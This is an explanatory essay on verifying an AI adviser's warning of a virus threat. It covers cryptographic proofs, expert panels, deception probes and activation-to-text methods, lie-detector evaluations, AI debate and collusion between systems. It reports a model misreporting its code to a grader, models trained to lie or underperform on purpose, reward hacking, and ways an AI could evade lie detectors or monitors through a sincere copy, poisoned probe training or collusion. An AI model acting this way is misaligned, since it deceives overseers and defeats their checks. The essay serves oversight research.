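The result holds even if the partner can spend far longer on the check than the original tests took, as long as that time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of tests. With exponential time, the partner could read the whole table and wouldn't need a prover. The result also holds for protocols that leak some information about the molecule but not enough to identify it.

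Spot checks don't avoid the problem, because a single question about the molecule can give away its structure. Debate, in which a second AI system challenges the first, doesn't avoid it either. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the verifier. If only the first knows it, the verifier and the challenger act as a single verifier, and the same proof applies.

The theorem shows that no method works for every claim, but some dangerous claims may still be checkable. In the table, one molecule's results reveal nothing about another's, but biologists might learn something about a virus from a harmless relative. The verifier in the theorem also has to put each question to the oracle directly, whereas warhead inspectors can watch a measurement of an object hidden in a container.

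### Signed test results

Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem, in which the laboratory signs its results. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. For the virus, it would work like this:

1. The adviser has a laboratory test the virus. The laboratory signs a record of what it tested and what it found.
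2. The adviser keeps the record secret.
3. The adviser gives the officials a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a record with valid signatures and that the results support its conclusion.

Checking a signature is a computation that requires only the laboratory's public key, so the officials don't have to question the laboratory about the virus. The method works for fragile claims as well as robust ones and doesn't require an honest opponent, but the adviser must be unable to break the cryptography.

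The officials now have to trust the signer. The laboratory's staff see the virus and could leak it, and a bribed or deceived technician could sign a false result. Anyone who steals the laboratory's key could also sign false results. Requiring signatures from two laboratories would force a forger to steal two keys, but it would let more people see the virus.

A signature doesn't prove where the sample came from. The laboratory may truthfully certify that vial 7 infects human cells, even if the adviser had the virus made and sent it there. Engel and Danagoulian describe a way to address the same problem with warheads, in which inspectors and hosts would pick a weapon at random during an unannounced visit to a missile base, then escort it together under tamper-proof seals. Police and outside observers could do the same with vials, starting at the warehouse.

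### Panels, sealed laboratories and partial disclosure

A simpler option is to show everything to a small panel of experts with security clearances, who report only their verdict. If the panel's endorsement multiplied the odds by 4, as the scientists' did in the earlier example, the probability of the threat would rise from 47% to 78%. But the adviser would have to persuade only a few people, and no outsider could find their mistakes. A larger panel might be harder to mislead but would be more likely to leak. If each member independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five members and 33% with 20. Members could also become targets because of what they know, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard.

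A sealed laboratory would have no outside connections and would report only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether the vials contain an unknown virus. This is a kind of information barrier, and Kowitt and colleagues point out that such barriers shift the problem of verification from the object to the equipment. A chip can have millions of components too small for X-rays to show, so inspectors can't rule out hidden functions. The device Kowitt and colleagues built avoids digital electronics and has about 500 parts, all large enough to inspect. Someone could still substitute a part at the factory or during shipping. A virus laboratory would be harder to inspect because its sequencing machines contain computers. The officials also couldn't follow up a surprising result without letting more information out.

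With partial disclosure, the adviser shows what is safe and withholds the rest. Computer security researchers make a similar compromise when they report a flaw privately and publish it only after giving others time to fix it. This works less well for a virus, since there may be no vaccine for a long time. If the adviser decides what is too dangerous to show, it can also hide whatever contradicts its claim, so the panel should make that decision. Even pieces that look harmless can add up to a recipe, as Google's earlier papers did for Schrottenloher.

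### Combining the methods for the virus

The officials should start with the address, which they can safely give to the police. If a raid finds vials, the police should take them under seal to two isolated laboratories. The laboratories would give signed answers to a few agreed questions without releasing the sequence.

If the adviser says it already has the sequence, it could give the panel a copy on a sealed disk before the raid, and one of the laboratories could later compare it with what is in the vials. A match would show that the adviser knew what the vials contained, which would make an honest mistake less likely. It would not rule out deceit, because an adviser that had planted the vials would also know their contents.

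If the police find no vials, the sequence is much weaker evidence. To test the virus directly, a laboratory would have to build it, which could create the danger the officials want to prevent. Even a successful test would show only that such a virus is possible, not that a group has one. The officials would learn more about the group from its purchases, payments and deliveries, which they can investigate without handling the virus.

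## Looking inside the system for what it believes

Even a matching sequence would not rule out deceit, so the officials could try to look inside the adviser to check whether it is lying. Interpretability is a set of methods for examining an AI system's internal activity to work out what the system represents or computes. It could give the officials evidence of what the adviser believes, apart from what it says.

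Today's language models are neural networks, which process text in layers. At each layer, and for each token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Anyone who runs the model can record these lists, but the numbers have no labels, so researchers have to work out what the patterns in them represent.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, sets out the central difficulty. It describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show after each action it might take. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so that the picture looks fine whatever has happened. In the standard example, the AI guards a diamond in a vault. It may foresee that a thief will take the diamond and rig the camera to keep showing it. The AI's activations then contain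 the fact that the diamond is gone, even though the video shows it in place.

People would like to train a second program, called a reporter, to read those activations and answer questions. They could try this:

1. Choose simple situations in which people can tell what happened to the diamond.
2. Ask the reporter whether the diamond is still there.
3. Adjust the reporter until its answers match the human ones.
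4. Ask it about a situation that people can't judge.

Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in the first three steps. A "direct translator" reports what the AI knows, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers match whenever that person would judge correctly. But if a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

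More careful training examples don't solve this. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that if the human answers contain no mistakes, an AI that tells the truth and a simulator that says what the questioner thinks is true fit them equally well. If the answers do contain mistakes, the simulator fits them better because it makes the same ones.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that compares two worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. A person would see the same thing in both, so a simulator has to give the same answer in both. Trainers could therefore reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter that gave the wrong answer in both worlds would get the same reward.

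In the virus case, a human simulator would report that the threat is real whenever the adviser's evidence was good enough to convince the officials. The officials would hear their own opinion repeated and might mistake it for independent confirmation. They could train a reporter on questions they can check, such as whether a shipment arrived, but they would rely on it to answer a question they can't settle themselves.

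### Activation probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one chosen property in a model's activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train one to detect deception:

1. Instruct a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one.
2. Under each instruction, feed in the same factual statement as if the model were making it, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the…".
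3. Record the activations at one layer, but leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe can't learn from whether the finished statement is true.
4. Give each number in the activation a weight, and choose the weights so that the weighted sum is high under the deceptive instruction and low under the honest one.
5. To check a new answer, average the activations over the answer and calculate the weighted sum.

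A probe takes very little compute to run and might catch a lie that can't be detected from the text. But it learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be deception. Natarajan and colleagues measured how well probes detect lies using the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, where guessing gives 0.5. The standard probe averaged 0.689 across ten sets of test cases, but scored 0.374 on one set of lies about known facts, which is worse than guessing.

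The wording of the two instructions in the first step explained about 71% of the variation among 2,000 probes. When the researchers picked the best wording for each test set after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797. Officials could match the probe to the lie this way only if they knew beforehand how the adviser would deceive them.

A model's internal activations often contain the information a probe needs to detect a lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a model that denied knowing a user's gender. A probe trained on other kinds of lies scored 0.40 at one layer and 0.56 at a deeper one, but a probe trained on half of these denials scored 1.00 on the other half. When the model lied by denying that it knew the answer to a hazardous question, the two kinds of probe scored about 0.14 and 0.95, respectively.

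Some of that success may come from recognising a phrase. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Lies* that nearly all the lies about hazardous questions are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 on one model, without using any activations. They then compared lies and honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." On two of four models, none of their three main detectors based on role-played deception did better than random patterns in this comparison.

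Al Zami and colleagues also built a detector for whether a model knows an answer. They asked a model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, wrote the same denial into its reply each time, and looked for the difference in its activations. The detector separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. With cutoffs that flagged 1% of honest answers, the best of six detectors caught at most 47% of the lies.

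### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for something its builders thought of in advance. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that describes whatever an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor:

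1. The researchers record an activation while the original model processes a text.
2. The verbalizer receives the activation, but not the text, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

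Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that the second copy reconstructs the activation from its description because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the description directly. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries much of the same information as the activation. The method scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

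A readable description can still be wrong. Because training rewards only how closely the reconstruction matches the original, the two copies could develop a private code that hides information in ordinary-looking text. The researchers tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes would probably have disrupted a code, but they made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

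A bigger problem is that the verbalizer, which is a language model, can make things up. Given an activation from a text about Korean history, it named a source that the text never mentioned. Such false claims were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers could check these claims by reading the text, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

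They therefore tested whether editing a description would change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

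Another experiment comes closer to testing a belief. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions implied that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activation to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed what the model expected and not just which word it produced. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

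The researchers also asked whether the model suspected that it was being tested. Its true suspicion is unobservable, so they changed the circumstances and checked that the readings moved the right way:

- The descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced the suspicion.
- They did so in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests.
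- When the researchers rewrote test questions to be more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried.

These results show that the readings rise and fall with the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but we can't tell from a reading how strong that suspicion is. A reading of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test.

For the officials, such descriptions would be most useful as leads. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it switched to Russian. That led the researchers to faulty training data in which translated questions had untranslated answers. Similarly, if a description of the adviser's activations mentioned a supplier the adviser had never named, the police could visit the supplier. Whatever they found there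 would be evidence that didn't depend on the description being right.

Descriptions can also expose a trick. In one training run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying that it had not. The descriptions portrayed this line as a way to mislead the grader, although nothing in the model's written output did.

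The human simulator problem could recur here in a milder form. Before the main training, the researchers trained the verbalizer on summaries, generated by another Claude model, of what a language model might be thinking about. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, so a verbalizer could describe the thoughts that a reader would expect. They also warn that some information in an activation may be impossible to put into words. Describing every token also takes too much computation to be practical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and an adviser that had read a year of shipping records would have processed far more.

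### Finding lies to test on

To measure how well a lie detector works, researchers need examples they know are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have suitable examples. They are most concerned about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the system believes and wants, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

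A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play, may be trying to mislead its owner or may just have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could act sceptical and see whether the dog changes its approach. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments on AI systems, in which researchers vary what a system believes and watch how its behaviour changes.

Researchers often get a model to lie by telling it to play a deceptive character. It is unclear whether such a model intends to deceive anyone or is just following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere. Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems, including labels based on a model's written reasoning and models trained to deceive. They expect these to help but not to be enough.

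*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, combines those two approaches. It defines a lie as a statement that the model believes is false, whatever the model's motive. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. The researchers examined seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

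They then trained 13 models to lie, using seven hidden behaviours and two versions of Qwen, an open Chinese model. One of these models treats its user as female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender, although it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this.

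Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed its hidden belief. They also tested some of the models on tasks unlike those in training. On these tasks, the older version of Qwen with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases, and the newer version did so in 78%. The models that had learned to fail at maths on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

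### How four detectors did

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on these models, and also on models that had only received an instruction to lie:

- An instruction probe, of the kind that Natarajan and colleagues studied.
- A "did you lie?" probe, which reads the model's activation as it answers that question.
- A log-probability detector, which asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect statement and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards each answer.
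- A judge, here OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's answer and written reasoning.

They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The table gives medians for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
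|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Log-probability detector | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained liars. Cooney and colleagues caution that this is partly a result of how they chose the lies. They kept only those where the written reasoning revealed the belief, so a judge that read the reasoning was bound to do well. They also did not tell the models to hide anything from the judge.

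The instruction probe's performance dropped partly because of where the researchers set its threshold for flagging lies. Its AUC on the trained liars was 0.75, so it still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers. But the researchers had set the threshold using ordinary conversations, and there the probe was barely better than chance at telling the trained liars' lies from honest answers. The "did you lie?" probe seems to have failed for a different reason. It scored 0.85 on models that had only been instructed to keep a gender secret, so its decline probably came from training the secret into the models rather than from the kind of secret.

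Small errors in a test can also make a detector look much better than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that an instruction probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could show with at least 95% confidence what a model believes, for example that it does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider this well out of reach for current methods and point out that a model may have a harmful goal without being aware of it. They think the weak hope, that detectors could be one useful tool among several, is still plausible. Officials who hand over ports and networks because a detector classifies the adviser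 as sincere would be relying on the strong hope.

### Less of the reasoning is in writing

The judge was the best of the four detectors, but it depends on models writing down their reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, as the systems write down less of their reasoning.

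Developers see the same trend. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This was one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. It had aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts that people can understand. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

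### How much a "sincere" reading is worth

Suppose the officials have a lie detector that works on the adviser, and it indicates that the adviser believes its own warning. How much this helps depends on why the adviser raises false alarms. In the earlier example, the false-alarm rate was 1 in 1,000 and the warning was 47% likely to be true. Suppose a fifth of those false alarms are honest mistakes and the rest are lies. In 100,000 weeks, the adviser would report 90 real threats, make about 20 honest mistakes and tell about 80 lies.

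A detector that is right 65% of the time, on both sincere statements and lies, would classify 65% of true reports as sincere. It would also classify 65% of honest mistakes as sincere, because the adviser believes those too, and 35% of lies. The table shows how many of each kind would get through.

| Reports | Real threats | Honest mistakes | Lies | Probability that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
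| All reports | 90 | 20 | 80 | 47% |
| "Sincere" from a detector that is right 65% of the time | 59 | 13 | 28 | 59% |
| "Sincere" from a detector that is right 82% of the time | 74 | 16 | 14 | 71% |
| "Sincere" from a perfect detector | 90 | 20 | 0 | 82% |

Even with a perfect lie detector, the officials could be only 82% confident that the warning is true, because a sincere system can be wrong. To reach 99% with the same detector, they would need an adviser that honestly raised a false alarm only about 1 time in 100,000. Better interpretability can't remove this limit as long as it shows only whether the adviser believes what it says.

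An alarm from the detector can be much more informative than a "sincere" reading. In the best case from Al Zami and colleagues, a detector catches 47% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers. A "sincere" reading from that detector would raise the probability of the threat from 47% to 59%, but an alarm would lower it to about 2%. An alarm could therefore give officials good reason to refuse the adviser's request, even if a "sincere" reading would not give them good reason to grant it.

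A detector could also strengthen physical evidence by helping to rule out that the adviser planted it. Finding vials helps to rule out an honest mistake by the adviser, but in the earlier example it raised the probability of the threat to only 63%, because the police had a 50% chance of finding planted vials if there was no threat. The officials could then ask the adviser whether it had arranged for the vials to be there. If it says no and a detector that is right 82% of the time classifies the answer as sincere, the probability rises to 89%, assuming that only the adviser would have planted them.

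### Would a detector work on a superintelligence?

All these tests involved systems far weaker than the adviser. The best evidence that detectors would still work comes from the 31 models that Cooney and colleagues instructed to lie, which had between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. This may be because more capable models represent more clearly whether their statements are true.

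Officials with access to the adviser's activations could train a probe on the adviser itself, rather than use one built for a weaker model. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model. Officials could instruct the adviser to lie about facts they already know and record how its activations differ from when it answers truthfully. To keep a complicated lie consistent, the adviser may also need to keep track of the truth, which the probe could then detect.

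This trend, however, covers only lies told on instruction. Cooney and colleagues don't know whether it extends to models trained to lie, and every detector that didn't read the reasoning did much worse on those models. They also did not train any model to evade a detector. A superintelligence that knew about the probe might learn to lie without producing the pattern the probe detects, or might tell the officials' practice lies in a way that trained the probe to detect the wrong pattern. The officials could not easily discover this, because they would have no confirmed examples of the adviser's real lies to test the probe on.

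Researchers' methods for confirming beliefs have a similar gap. To show that a test model is lying, they need some sign of what it believes, so they can only build tests from lies they can already detect. A superintelligence's most dangerous lies might leave no such sign. For now, this strengthens the case against assuming that detectors will transfer to a superintelligence, at least where officials would rely on one to clear the adviser. Detection does improve as models become more capable, but that finding comes from the kind of lie that is easiest to detect.

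A deceitful system might evade the detector by delivering its lie through a copy that believes it. One copy of the adviser could forge the shipping records, and another copy, which had seen only the records, could brief the officials. Al Zami and colleagues note that a model could similarly deceive people by switching to an ignorant persona that never lies. If the adviser delivered half of its 80 lies through a sincere copy, a "sincere" reading from a perfect detector would raise the probability of the threat to only 60%, instead of 82%. The officials would therefore have to examine every copy that handled the evidence, including any the adviser had not told them about.

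## Asking other AI systems

The officials could also ask other superintelligences. Unlike human experts, these might be able to assess the adviser's reasoning, but how strongly their agreement supports the claim depends on how independent they are.

### Independence

Two systems are independent in the relevant sense if, given the truth, an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely. For false alarms, this means:

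P(B reports | A reports, no threat) = P(B reports | no threat)

The words "given the truth" are needed because two accurate systems will usually agree simply by being right. Officials should worry about how often both systems would report a threat when there is none.

Suppose three systems each report 90% of real threats and raise a false alarm once in 1,000 weeks. As before, the weekly chance of a real threat is 1 in 1,000, so a report from one system makes the threat 47% likely. If the systems are independent, all three will report a real threat 73% of the time, but they will raise a false alarm together only once in a billion weeks. A report from all three would therefore make the threat nearly certain.

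Now suppose that when one system raises a false alarm, there is a 10% chance that the other two do too. In 100,000 weeks, all three would report 73 real threats and about 10 that did not exist, so a threat they agreed on would be only 88% likely to be real.

| How often one false alarm brings the other two along | Joint false alarms in 100,000 weeks | Probability that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
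| Only by coincidence | 0.0001 | over 99.999% |
| 1% of the time | 1 | 99% |
| 10% of the time | 10 | 88% |
| 50% of the time | 50 | 59% |

Consulting more systems doesn't help if the same cause misleads them all. A hundred systems with the 10% problem would still raise a joint false alarm once in 10,000 weeks. Even if they never missed a real threat, a threat they all reported would be at most 91% likely to be real.

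Systems can share errors for several reasons, and each calls for a different precaution.

| What the systems share | How it could cause a joint false alarm | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned that a harmless pattern of purchases indicates a weapons project | Choose systems trained on different material |
| Developer | The same training methods made both too quick to raise alarms | Use systems from rival companies or countries |
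| Sensors | Both read the same forged shipping records | Give each system its own sources |
| Incentives | Both would gain power in an emergency | Let one gain by exposing the other's errors |
| Communication | One told the other what to report | Record each answer before the systems can exchange any |

Officials have the most control over sensors, and separate sensors exposed the nuclear false alarm of 1979. Officials have much less control over training data, because developers tend to draw on the same public internet.

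### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In a comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

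Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this trend continues, the most capable systems will also be the least independent of one another. Some of the similarity may come from the questions, though, because those that strong models still miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

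Shared errors also limit how accurate a vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't show which one.

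Forecasts resemble warnings more closely than exam answers do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates how dependent the models were, because Spiro calculated their errors on each event by subtracting the same outcome from every forecast. Two forecasters who answered 60% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. More worryingly, all three models overestimated how likely the events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A shared bias in that direction would produce false alarms from several models at once.

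None of these figures can replace the 10% in the example. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, but officials need to know how often one system makes the same error as another when either is wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a closer measure. Among pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, it counts how many have the same wrong answer twice. But it uses multiple-choice science questions, which are a poor guide to how often two systems would report the same nonexistent plot.

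### Debate

Instead of counting votes, officials could have the systems argue with each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly:

1. Two systems receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
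4. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's errors.

Suppose the adviser says a company bought a fermenter for the group. The adviser's opponent replies that the company makes yoghurt. The adviser says the company has no customers, the opponent names one, and an official calls that customer. The full case may rest on millions of records, but the debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can settle.

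Debate can also settle some fragile claims that random checks cannot. Suppose a system makes the earlier claim that an odd number of a million samples are infected, and its opponent knows the true results. Each system states how many samples are infected in each half. If their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so they split that half and repeat the process. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single sample, which a laboratory can test. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. They also prove that with perfect play, debate lets a weak judge answer any question in PSPACE, the class that interactive proofs cover.

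In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier given only six pixels of each image, like the one in the rewinding test. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random to 88.9% when two debating systems chose them.

The debate proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They also point out that a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody reveals the coin. A debate about what one AI in the group intends could fail for the same reason.

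### Flaws that neither side can find

The original theory of AI debate assumes that the honest side has enormous computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which an honest system needs only a manageable amount, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that humans can judge. Otherwise a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments (Barnes, 2020), which contain a flaw that neither side can locate.

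*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which, and there is no known fast method for that.

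The judge can't reject every long argument whose steps nobody can fully guarantee, because an honest case may be like that too. In debates between people about physics problems, the dishonest side could often build arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones. The adviser's case might have 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is only 37%, yet an opponent may be unable to fault any particular step.

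Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. A prover divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. An estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until they reach a question that a human can answer.
5. The prover earns more the further off the estimates were, but only if it named the right direction.

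With the ten ranges, the estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which rejects the conclusion without locating the flaw. If the prover can't find the flaw either, it will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is only 10 points too low. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is at most 1 point, so the prover gains very little.

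An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with computing effort comparable to the prover's, as long as each round has only a few subclaims. But an honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing, however the errors are arranged. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem.)

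If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies find it works, so ρ is 4. A 1% chance of error in each study then creates at most a 4% chance that the claim is wrong. For an argument with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

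The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when training a system, because a rejected answer does little harm. But if the officials reject a true warning, a pandemic could follow. An honest adviser could lose this kind of debate if the only link between the group and the virus is one phone number.

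### Debates with human and AI judges

Researchers call it "consultancy" when a person has to accept or reject one system's answer (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). Experiments often compare debate with consultancy to see how much an opponent helps.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known technologies, and about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. *AI Debate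 Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with accuracy of 70.1% after debates and 60.0% after consultancies.

Debate therefore helped people but left them far from reliable. If a judge is right 57.6% of the time about both true and false warnings, a verdict for the adviser would raise the probability of the virus threat only from 47% to 55%. Carro and colleagues got their best result, 65.3%, by combining several people's votes and weighting the confident ones more. A verdict that accurate would raise the probability to 63%. Officials with a staff and access to the records could probably do better than volunteers who read a short exchange.

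A debater can also win votes without better evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the judge's mind. Sometimes that side was accusing the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so these tactics may usually have less effect. But a superintelligence could also test its arguments before using them.

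Results with AI judges are mixed. In one test by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, a strong model proposed solutions to coding and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

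In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting right answers stayed about the same. Officials need this improvement because accepting a wrong answer corresponds to believing a false alarm. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so officials short of time could ask for one written critique and skip the rebuttals.

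A critic can mislead the judge too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. But in early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words.

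*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative to debate in which two systems work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with it than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. If officials used this format, the two systems would no longer be opponents with a reason to expose each other's lies.

### Shared interests and collusion

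*A model of expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, extends the economic theory of cheap talk to a decision maker who consults two experts with their own interests, who speak in turn. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed. In that case, they may reveal everything if they can rebut each other.

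If the adviser's goal is a stronger response than the facts justify, a second system with the same goal has no reason to correct it. The officials would learn more from a system whose goal is to keep the ports open. They could try to train such a system by rewarding it for exposing false alarms, though they can't be sure its goals will match its rewards.

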